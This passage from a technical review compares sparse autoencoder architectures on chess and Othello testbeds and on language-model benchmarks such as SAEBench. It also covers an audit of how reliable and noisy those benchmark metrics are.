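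At this roughly matched L0, board reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, a much wider spread than the chess comparison suggests. However, the set includes SpaDE and its variant, and an L0 of 219 is 43% of the number of dimensions. The paper plots reconstruction and coverage for each architecture but reports only this range in numbers, so it gives no numerical ranking on either metric.

It does report a best SAE on another task, detecting illegal moves without labels. The detector measures how far the SAE's code changes from one move to the next, and flags a move if the changes from then on are unusually small compared with those just before it. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random illegal move as more suspicious than a random legal one, so guessing would give 0.50. The raw activations scored 0.68. Several SAEs scored higher, and the gated SAE was best at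 about 0.75.

This result is a weak reason to prefer gated SAEs for finding features. The detector uses distances between whole codes and does not test whether individual latents represent anything in particular. The experiment also used only one SAE per architecture. The five older SAEs, including TopK, were trained on raw activations, while BatchTopK and the two SpaDE versions were trained on standardised ones, so a difference between TopK and BatchTopK could come from the preprocessing.

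Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, used coverage to compare chess transformers whose own neurons might be easier to interpret. An SAE with 4,096 latents scored 0.45 on their standard model. When they made the hidden layers four times as wide, with a similar total number of parameters, the model's ordinary neurons scored 0.53 without any SAE. The comparison doesn't rank SAEs, but it shows that a typical SAE scores well below the metric's maximum.

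### The choice of properties

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions". Researchers choose which properties of the board to test, although the correct values can be read from the board itself. In Othello, for example, a researcher who had scored SAEs on black and white discs over all moves might have concluded that every architecture had failed, when the network was representing discs as "mine" and "theirs".

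Other latents that Karvonen and colleagues found do not fit the list well even with the right point of view. One responded to a rook threatening a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. The closest strategic property is that the player can capture the opponent's queen, but pieces other than rooks can also do this. The latent would therefore have low recall as a detector of that property and little effect on coverage, although a chess player would immediately recognise what it represents.

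*Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the chess model Maia-2 by another team, uses a very different list of 172 properties. Of these, 128 concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, and none simply records which piece stands where. Linear probes detected them with an average accuracy of about 96%. A reasonable list can therefore omit whole sets of properties that a chess network represents in readable form.

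Leaving a property off the list can distort a ranking if some architectures are more likely than others to find it, which may be the case here. The nested losses of a Matryoshka SAE encourage general latents, but a list mostly of single pieces on single squares has few entries that such latents could match. A list with more general properties might separate Matryoshka from the other architectures on the same chess model, even with the same SAEs.

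## Rankings on language-model benchmark suites

Researchers cannot determine what a language model represents from the text alone, as they can from the moves of a chess game, so benchmark suites measure how well an SAE preserves the model's behaviour or how well its latents match human-labelled concepts, such as the first letter of a word or the profession in a biography. SAEBench measures both for seven architectures: ReLU, gated, p-annealed, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka.

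Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs for the suite. They trained each architecture with roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and aimed for six values of L0 between 20 and 640. The activations came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. All the SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences in scores. Only the TopK family hits its target L0 exactly, so comparing SAEs at equal L0 usually means comparing curves through several SAEs instead of single scores.

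### How the eight metrics work

**Loss recovered**, familiar from the chess study, is the suite's main reconstruction score. If the model's next-token loss is $H_{\text{orig}}$ with the original activation, $H^*$ with the reconstruction and $H_0$ with a vector of zeros, then

$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page about one JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, lists a loss of 2.94 for the original model, 3.05 with the SAE's output substituted in, and 12.44 with a vector of zeros substituted instead, which give a score of 0.99. An SAE that raised the loss twice as much would still score 0.98, because the zeros raise it far more. Small differences on this metric can therefore be meaningful.

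In **automated interpretation**, a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. The judge then uses this description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the latent. Four of the 14 activate it, and the other ten are random. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents that are not dead. If none of the random passages activated the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would score 0.71.

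**Sparse probing** covers 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a product review is positive. For each task, the evaluation averages every latent's activation over each text and finds the latent whose average differs most between "yes" and "no" examples. It then trains a logistic regression on that latent alone and measures accuracy on new texts. Variants use the top two or five latents. A classifier that used raw coordinates of the activation instead of latents scored 0.65.

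**Absorption** is measured using the first letters of words. A supervised probe provides a direction for "starts with S", and sparse probing finds the SAE's main latents for that letter. A word shows absorption when the main latents account for less of the letter's direction than the activation contains and other latents make up some of the difference. If the main latents contribute $M$ and the others $A$, the word's score is $A/(M+A)$. For example, if the main latent contributes 1 on the word "short" and a latent for "short" contributes 3, the score is 0.75. Words without absorption score zero. SAEBench averages the scores over all words that the probe classifies correctly and reports one minus the average, so higher is better.

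**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased classifier. It might learn to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it picks up gender as well as profession. The evaluation sets the 20 latents most relevant to gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

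Here $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the accuracies before and after this change, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80 and the directly trained classifier reaches 0.95, the score is 0.5.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** extends the idea to several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, each with its own probe. The evaluation zeroes the latents most relevant to one class and measures how much each probe's accuracy falls. The score is the average fall for the targeted class minus the average fall for the others. If removing the accountant latents lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 0.20 and each other probe's by 0.03, the difference is 0.17.

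**RAVEL** tests whether latents can be used to change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, the evaluation copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and has the model complete sentences about Paris. Ideally, the model now places Paris in Japan but still completes the sentence about its language with "French". A mask trained on labelled examples selects which latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. A supervised method that learns its own directions scored 0.87.

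**Unlearning** tests whether an SAE can suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. The evaluation finds latents that fire often on biology papers but rarely on Wikipedia, then sets them to large negative values whenever they fire. It tries 16 settings, keeps those with at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions, and records the lowest accuracy on the biology questions among those. Gemma-2-2B performed well enough on only one of the existing question sets, so the metric covers a single topic.

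### The order on each metric

SAEBench presents most of its scores as curves, and its text gives a complete ranking only for loss recovered. The table below covers SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of roughly 40 to 200 except in the loss-recovered rows.

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | BatchTopK | TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealed (in that order) | ReLU |
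| Loss recovered, L0 100–500 | BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka (about level) | | p-annealed, ReLU |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | the other five, with p-annealed ahead of gated | ReLU |
| SCR | Matryoshka | the other five | ReLU |
| TPP | Matryoshka | the other five | ReLU |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | the other five | ReLU |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Matryoshka, or close to it | the rest, in a narrow range | unclear |
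| Automated interpretation | no clear order | | |
| Unlearning | no clear order | | |

Only Matryoshka and ReLU rank consistently on several metrics. In a March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues write that the other five architectures are often hard to tell apart. The paper lists sparse probing among Matryoshka's best results, while the update describes Matryoshka as only near best on it, which suggests that differences on this metric are small. But on absorption and SCR, the paper reports that Matryoshka leads by 30–40%.

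The order among gated, p-annealed and plain ReLU SAEs depends on the metric. In SAEBench, gated SAEs reconstruct better than ReLU SAEs, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues had reported in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Three later designs reconstruct better than both. Gated SAEs also beat p-annealed SAEs on loss recovered but consistently do worse on absorption. Both outperform plain ReLU SAEs on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL.

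The chess results were similar. Gated SAEs scored higher than p-annealed ones on loss recovered, and plain ReLU SAEs scored lower than both on coverage. Discarding plain ReLU because of these results would have been a reasonable choice for Gemma-2-2B, at least at the usual values of L0.

### What better reconstruction costs

Ranking by loss recovered at a low L0 puts BatchTopK first and Matryoshka fifth. Bussmann and colleagues report that at an L0 of 40, BatchTopK explained 72% of the variance and Matryoshka 70%, but BatchTopK had about ten times as much absorption. BatchTopK also needed three latents on average to represent a first letter, while Matryoshka needed one.

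The two points have little effect on the language model's next-token loss at larger values of L0. At those values, when Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into Gemma-2-2B, the loss with Matryoshka was comparable to the loss with other architectures. On automated interpretation, Matryoshka scored about the same as BatchTopK and better than many of the other architectures.

These results do not independently confirm SAEBench. Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs and used SAEBench's evaluations to compare them with the six other architectures from the SAEBench collection. The two papers also share two authors. The Matryoshka paper adds ablations that help show why the reconstruction ranking differs from the others.

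A BatchTopK SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with only one group of latents, so intermediate designs are possible. In one ablation, Bussmann and colleagues weighted each nested loss in proportion to the number of latents it added. With prefixes of 25%, 50% and 100% of the latents, the weights were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of a third each. After 200 million training tokens, this version matched BatchTopK's next-token loss but did worse than the equally weighted version on absorption and SCR.

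Changing the number of groups had a similar effect. With three groups instead of five, loss recovered improved while absorption and SCR got worse. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but loss recovered and automated interpretation scores clearly fell. The nested losses therefore seem to improve the latents but worsen reconstruction somewhat, to a degree that depends on their settings. A Matryoshka SAE's rank on either kind of metric depends partly on those settings.

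Matryoshka's wins on absorption, SCR, TPP and sparse probing probably overlap a good deal, so they are weaker evidence of general superiority than four independent wins would be. All four metrics start from a fairly general concept that people have labelled, and they give higher scores to SAEs that concentrate it in a few latents. For example, an SAE that spreads a profession over 40 latents will score badly when the evaluation zeroes only 20 of them or when a probe can use only one.

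Bussmann and colleagues provide some supporting evidence that doesn't depend on labels. They trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first to measure how well a smaller set of common components could explain them. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance among BatchTopK's directions and 42% among Matryoshka's. Matryoshka latents therefore seem to share less information with one another, although this test doesn't show that they match the model's real features.

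### Width, L0 and the choice of model

Matryoshka's lead is clearest at 65,000 latents, and the SAEBench update warns that the lead may shrink or disappear at smaller widths. As width grows, loss recovered and automated interpretation generally improve for every architecture. Absorption gets worse for all of them, but only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fall for most architectures but generally rise for Matryoshka.

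Karvonen and colleagues tested whether SCR fell in wider SAEs because zeroing 20 latents affects a smaller share of them. The decline generally persisted when they zeroed between 5 and 500 latents. They suspect that wider SAEs split general concepts into narrower ones, and that the nested losses prevent this. ReLU SAEs fit this explanation less well because their SCR scores also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though they remained the lowest.

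The Gemma Scope collection extends the range of widths to a million latents on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It contains only JumpReLU SAEs, so it can't be used to rank architectures. As at smaller widths, loss recovered and automated interpretation improve as width increases, while absorption, SCR and TPP deteriorate. A comparison at 4,000 latents could therefore miss this deterioration, which is what makes Matryoshka SAEs attractive at larger widths.

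The ranking also depends on L0. Matryoshka often loses its lead at L0 above 200, where ReLU SAEs have the highest scores of all on sparse probing with one latent, despite coming last on five other metrics. TPP and RAVEL scores are unexpectedly highest at L0 above 400, so choosing L0 to maximise either score would mean leaving the range in which Matryoshka reliably leads. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across metrics.

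Rankings can differ even between language models. On Pythia-160M, reconstruction followed the same trends as on Gemma-2-2B, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear. Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on Gemma-2-2B because they think a model as small as Pythia-160M represents professions, demographics and spelling too weakly for these metrics to work well. That explanation is plausible, but a testbed in which Matryoshka wins can still match the SCR results on Gemma-2-2B and not those on Pythia-160M.

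Changing the training recipe can reverse an architecture's ranking. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other architectures. Karvonen and colleagues then retrained them with a newer recipe from Anthropic, and ReLU had the most absorption of any architecture. They believe the earlier SAEs did well because many of their latents were dead. Dead latents make an SAE effectively narrower, and narrower SAEs show less absorption.

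### Probing on 113 datasets

SAEBench's sparse probing scores compare SAEs with one another, but they don't measure whether any SAE detects concepts better than a classifier trained directly on the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, with tasks ranging from identifying a politician to judging whether one sentence implies another. The main experiments used JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, with TopK SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as a check.

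For each dataset, they took the activation at the last token and found the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They then trained a logistic regression on those latents. The competing methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used the original activations. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

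They then simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than when SAE probes were unavailable. SAE probes also did not help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison on data with wrong labels, SAE probes showed no meaningful advantage over ordinary logistic regression.

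SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French text and did not respond to the French translation of the phrase. A person reading its description might have expected it to represent the concept in any language.

On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes combine information from the whole text too.

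Supervised probes outperform SAEs on language models, as they did on SynthSAEBench and the board games. On language models, though, an SAE that loses to a probe may still have found the right features. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage for classification.

They also compared eight architectures, counting the original and updated ReLU recipes separately. They used the SAEBench SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. For each SAE, they averaged the AUC of probes with 16 latents over all datasets, and for each architecture they kept the best average at any L0. Newer architectures did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and explained little of the variation in scores.

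Several experimental choices made a tie more likely, so this result may not contradict Matryoshka's lead. The SAEs were narrower than those on which SAEBench found the clearest differences. A probe with 16 latents can recombine a concept that an SAE has split across three latents. Each architecture also used its own best L0, which could be above the range where Matryoshka leads. And a test for a trend over time can miss a difference between two architectures. The result does suggest that the choice of architecture matters little for training probes on many latents.

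### Matching pursuit on Gemma-2-2B

SAEBench did not test matching pursuit, the architecture with the best reconstruction and the lowest latent F1 on SynthSAEBench. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin trained matching pursuit, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 300 million tokens. The SAEs had about 32,000 latents and were trained at L0s of about 85 and 265.

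The three architectures had the following order at both values of L0:

| Metric | Order |
|---|---|
| Explained variance | matching pursuit, BatchTopK, Matryoshka |
| Sparse probing, 1 or 16 latents | BatchTopK and Matryoshka ahead of matching pursuit |
| Absorption | Matryoshka, BatchTopK, matching pursuit |

Matching pursuit was notably behind on the probing tasks, which came from the collection of Kantamneni and colleagues. The comparison separated these architectures, although largely the same kind of tasks had failed to distinguish the older ones. Matching pursuit's encoder differs far more from BatchTopK's than the encoders in SAEBench differ from one another, so a larger gap is not surprising.

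More surprisingly, matching pursuit scored much worse on absorption than the other two. Chanin had hoped it would reduce absorption, because *From Flat to Hierarchical* had presented it as a method for hierarchies. He suspects that its more expressive encoder lets it absorb more, which also improves reconstruction at a given L0.

For example, suppose a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular directions $f_p$ and $f_c$. One latent has the direction $f_p$, and another has already absorbed the parent and has the direction $(f_p + f_c)/\sqrt{2}$. On an input $f_p + f_c$, the latents' dot products with the input are 1 and about 1.41. Matching pursuit picks the second latent and subtracts its contribution, which leaves nothing, so the parent latent stays inactive. In a ReLU SAE, the parent latent would be inactive only if its encoder had learned to subtract the child's direction.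 Matching pursuit doesn't need to learn this, and it can use the saved step to represent something else.

A matching pursuit encoder alone doesn't guarantee good reconstruction. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) presents a method that also encodes by matching pursuit, but builds its dictionary from stored activations of the language model, repeatedly adding those that the existing dictionary approximates worst. Training takes about 1% of the time an SAE needs, but reconstruction is usually somewhat worse. The advantage Chanin found therefore depends on learning the directions together with the encoder.

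Chanin says his comparison was not rigorous. It involved only a few SAEs, and he did not measure SCR or TPP because both were too slow to run with matching pursuit. He trained the SAEs on 300 million tokens, fewer than many SAEs receive, though in SAEBench's checkpoints, TopK and ReLU SAEs had reached most of their final performance on many metrics by 50 million. His main matching pursuit SAEs were also slow to train, taking about a day compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE. A version with a fixed number of steps trained more than three times as fast and reconstructed slightly better, but it too did worse than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on probing.

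## How far the language-model rankings can be trusted

A testbed cannot predict a language-model ranking that changes when someone reruns the evaluation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked six of SAEBench's evaluations: sparse probing, a larger version of it called sae-probes, automated interpretation, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Sae-probes uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, while the original uses five. Chanin evaluated one SAE repeatedly, followed other SAEs through training, and scored synthetic SAEs whose quality he could calculate. He left out absorption because it diagnoses one failure and does not measure general quality, so his audit does not cover Matryoshka's large advantage on absorption.

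### Evaluating the same SAE again

Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on the same Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents. Any spread in the scores is therefore reseed noise. The table gives this noise as a percentage of the mean score.

| Metric | Mean score | Reseed noise | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
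| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
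| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 39% | 0.039 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one evaluation each, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If a single score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Chanin had only five runs from which to estimate $s$, so he used a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

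$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.776 \times 1.414\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

For TPP with 10 latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the SAE's score, so another SAE would have to score more than twice as high for a single run to show that it was better.

The RAVEL score averages two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the others. Each rate has noise of more than 2%, but the average has only 0.2%, presumably because a run that edits more aggressively gains on one rate and loses about as much on the other.

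Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. With $S$ seeds per SAE, the paper's formula is

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$$

For three seeds, this gives $2.776 \times 0.816 \approx 2.3$ standard deviations, and for five seeds $2.306 \times 0.632 \approx 1.5$. The paper prints 1.6 and 1.0, the values one gets without the $\sqrt{2}$. This mistake makes small differences look more reliable than they are. On SCR with 10 latents, where $s$ is 0.008, the correct threshold for three seeds is about 0.018, but the printed multiplier gives 0.013. A researcher using the printed multiplier would wrongly call a difference of 0.015 significant. The five-seed figure of 1.5 assumes that the researcher estimates $s$ from the new runs. Anyone who reuses the published $s$, which comes from five runs, needs about 1.8 standard deviations.

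These thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs. Chanin repeated the test on a narrower Gemma Scope SAE and on SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. The general pattern was the same, but the standard deviation of SCR with 500 latents ranged from 0.007 on the Llama SAE to 0.060 on the GPT-2 SAE. The thresholds are also meant for comparing a single pair of SAEs. Seven architectures form 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good, about one pair would look different at the 5% level.

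Reseed noise is too small to explain Matryoshka's lead on SCR. With 20 latents, the audited SAE scored 0.263, so a 30% lead would be about 0.08, which is above the formula's threshold of about 0.03. On TPP with 20 latents, reseed noise could explain a 30% lead, because the threshold of about 0.06 is larger than the SAE's entire score of 0.045.

### Following SAEs through training

Chanin trained two groups of SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each SAE with about 33,000 latents, and scored them repeatedly during training. The aim was to find out how much a score changes when an SAE is retrained and whether a metric can separate one design from another. Evaluating one SAE again does not show either.

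The SAEs in the first group were very different from each other. They were BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each at an L0 of 50 and 100, trained on 1.5 billion tokens. The second group contained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many prefix sizes, from one to four, were drawn at random at each training step. Chanin trained each variant on 300 million tokens with three random seeds, giving twelve SAEs.

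Most scores rose during training, but several SCR and TPP scores fell. TPP with 50 or more latents fell for all four SAEs in the first group. SCR with 10 latents, its standard setting, fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin takes these drops as evidence against the metrics, because more training should not make an SAE worse.

At small settings and an L0 of 50, SCR fell for BatchTopK SAEs but rose slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. This may instead reflect a real decline in the BatchTopK SAEs, if training gradually increases their absorption and Matryoshka's nested losses prevent that increase. This would not explain why SCR with 50 or more latents fell for Matryoshka too. On either reading, Matryoshka's lead on SCR depends on how long the SAEs trained, and at this L0 it would grow by about 0.07 per billion tokens.

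Chanin measured how well each metric separated the four SAEs in the first group by dividing the spread between their average scores by the jitter from one checkpoint to the next. At a ratio near 1, the differences between SAEs are no larger than the jitter, so picking the best SAE from one checkpoint is close to guessing. Explained variance had a ratio of 14. Among the measures of latent quality, sae-probes came next with 5 to 7, followed by sparse probing with one latent at 4.2. RAVEL had 2.6 and automated interpretation 1.8.

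Chanin then tested whether different metrics ranked the SAEs in the same order. In the first group, the mean Spearman correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44. Among the Matryoshka variants it was 0.08, so one metric's ranking barely predicted another's. The correlation between sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten was -0.4.

The 0.44 average only weakly supports rankings of architectures. The first group had only two architectures, and its SAEs also differed in L0, so some of the agreement may come from L0 differences. The average also counts one metric at several settings as several metrics, and we would expect SCR with 10 latents to agree with SCR with 20.

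For the Matryoshka variants, Chanin used the three seeds to divide the variance in each score among the variants, the training seeds and the checkpoints. He counted a metric as reliable if the variants accounted for more than 20% of the variance. Only 7 of 34 metrics passed: four basic measures such as explained variance and the share of latents alive, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. For sparse probing with one latent, the variants accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seeds for 71%. This metric's reseed noise of 1.2% therefore greatly understates how much the score would change if a researcher trained the same design again.

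RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful. Chanin chose the 20% cut-off from a simulation that treated all the scores as independent, although each training run produced nine of them. For RAVEL, the variants account for 25% of the variance and the seeds for 26%. A standard F test on those shares gives a ratio of about 3, below the 4.07 needed for significance with four variants and three seeds per variant. Sae-probes passes the same test with a ratio of 8 or more.

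On nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three seeds produced a different best variant. If the winners were random, this would happen 38% of the time, or on about 13 metrics. The result fits the view that many of these rankings are noise, but Chanin does not count it as separate evidence.

### How noise limits agreement between rankings

Noise in either ranking lowers the correlation between a testbed and a language-model benchmark, even if the testbed is a perfect guide. The size of this effect depends on the reliability of each set of scores, which is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between SAEs. If the reliabilities are $R_A$ and $R_B$, then on average

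$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

The formula follows from the definition of a correlation, which is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Independent noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average but increases both standard deviations. At a reliability of 0.5, the noise has as much variance as the real differences, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as it would be without noise.

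Suppose a testbed has a reliability of 0.95 and a language-model metric has 0.5. If the true relation is perfect, the correlation will still come out at about

$$1 \times \sqrt{0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69$$

A researcher who found a correlation of 0.69 might conclude that the testbed captures only part of what matters, even though the shortfall comes entirely from noise. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for Spearman correlations.

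A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for some SAEBench scores. In Chanin's first group, the part of RAVEL that measures intended changes had a ratio of 1 between real spread and jitter, which corresponds to that reliability. Automated interpretation, with a ratio of 1.8, would have a reliability of about 0.76, which would cap its correlation with a testbed at 0.85. The cap for sae-probes would be about 0.96, so noise is a poor explanation for a low correlation between sae-probes and a testbed when the SAEs are very different.

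The cap is far lower for similar SAEs. If we treat the variance shares from the Matryoshka variants as rough reliabilities, the cap is about 0.5 for sae-probes with one latent and 0.2 for sparse probing with one latent. These figures are somewhat too low because they count steady improvement during training as noise. Even so, a testbed could rank such variants perfectly and still seem nearly useless when compared with a single language-model run.

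Most of the noise comes from the language-model scores. On SynthSAEBench, MCC varies so much less between training seeds than between architectures that its reliability is above 0.99. Averaging three independent runs on the language model would raise a reliability of 0.5 to 0.75. With a testbed reliability of 0.95, the cap on the observed correlation would then rise to 0.84. The runs have to include new training seeds, because repeating only the evaluation doesn't average out the variation between training runs.

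With only five architectures, a single correlation can fall well above or below its cap by chance. A metric can also be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, and averaging does not correct that.

### Scoring SAEs of known quality

To test whether SAEBench metrics measure the right thing, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, where he could calculate their true quality. The SAEs covered five architectures at seven values of L0. He built synthetic versions of three of the metrics. For example, a probing task could be to detect whether one particular feature is active, or whether at least one of two features is. The combinations stand in for human concepts that a language model splits between several features. He used groups of four sibling features for TPP and pairs of features from different trees for SCR. He could not test automated interpretation or RAVEL this way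 because they need real text and a real language model.

He then computed the Spearman correlation of each metric with MCC and latent F1 across the 35 SAEs:

| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with latent F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, single features | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features | 0.49 | -0.22 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combinations | 0.87 | 0.51 |
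| TPP, 10 latents | -0.03 | -0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.60 | -0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | -0.64 | -0.42 |

Sparse probing follows MCC fairly well, but its scores saturate near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing follows latent F1 less well because a probe can set its own threshold and ignore weak false activations. Matryoshka's advantage on SynthSAEBench is much larger on F1 than on MCC, so a language-model probing score might show only a small part of it.

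At its standard setting of 10 latents, TPP had no correlation with MCC and a negative correlation with F1. It also correlated better with MCC when the tasks concerned rare features that the SAEs were too narrow to track, which should not happen if TPP measures how well an SAE isolates its own features.

SCR with 10 latents does fairly well in the table, but Chanin found that SCR ranked an artificial SAE, built with the correct directions and activations for the 4,096 most common features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When he repeated the test on three modified datasets, with five SAEs each, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from -0.10 to 0.90. Five SAEs are too few for any one of these values to be reliable. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

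The evidence against SCR at low latent counts is weaker than the evidence against TPP. SCR's correlation with MCC stayed positive up to 20 latents, the number used in SAEBench's published comparison, and was negative at 50 and above. Matryoshka's lead on SCR may therefore reflect a real advantage, but it deserves less weight than its size suggests.

The 35 SAEs differ in L0 as well as architecture, which makes all of these correlations harder to interpret. At high L0, MCC holds up but F1 usually drops, so a metric that simply rose with L0 could correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1, as TPP with 500 latents does. Even the 0.87 correlation for sparse probing does not show that the metric ranks architectures correctly at equal L0.

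This test also uses SynthSAEBench as its standard, so it cannot be independent evidence that SynthSAEBench's rankings transfer to language models. If the synthetic features are unrealistic, a metric could fail on them and still work on Gemma-2-2B. The falling scores during training are useful here because they come from the language model itself.

### Shuffling the decoder

Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation do not use the decoder. They depend only on when and how strongly the latents fire, which the encoder and the firing rule determine.

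Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. As a second control, he gave an SAE random weights and tuned its threshold to match the original SAE's L0.

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
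| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | -0.002 | -0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Scores on RAVEL, SCR and TPP fell because these tests change latents and measure the effect on the reconstructed activation. For example, a latent for "France" that adds the direction for "comma" can't be used to edit facts about Paris. The paper describes all three falls as well outside the noise, but TPP's original score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so its fall of 0.042 is not clearly reliable.

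A shuffled decoder would be obvious from the SAE's reconstruction error, so the practical problem is subtler differences between decoders. Two SAEs with the same encoder would get the same score on all three encoder-based metrics even if one had a worse decoder, for instance because it mixed correlated features into its directions. These scores therefore cannot rank SAEs by the accuracy of their directions, which matters to anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations.

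MCC, by contrast, depends only on the decoder. Sparse probing can still correlate with it because the encoder and decoder are trained together, so SAEs with good decoder directions usually have encoders that detect features well. The correlation might not hold for an architecture or training change that improves only one of them.

### A synthetic test with much lower recovery

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* raises a more basic doubt about whether good scores show that an SAE has found real features at all. Korznikov and colleagues first generated synthetic data with 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The features activated independently, with about 20 active on each input. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, both matching the data. They measured a feature's recovery by its cosine similarity to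 the closest latent direction and used 0.8 as the threshold for a good match.

In a version of the data where every feature had the same probability, 0.00625, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features and BatchTopK recovered 3. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although they and BatchTopK each explained about 67% of the variance or slightly more.

In the other version, the probabilities ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.06, to imitate the many rare features of real models. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

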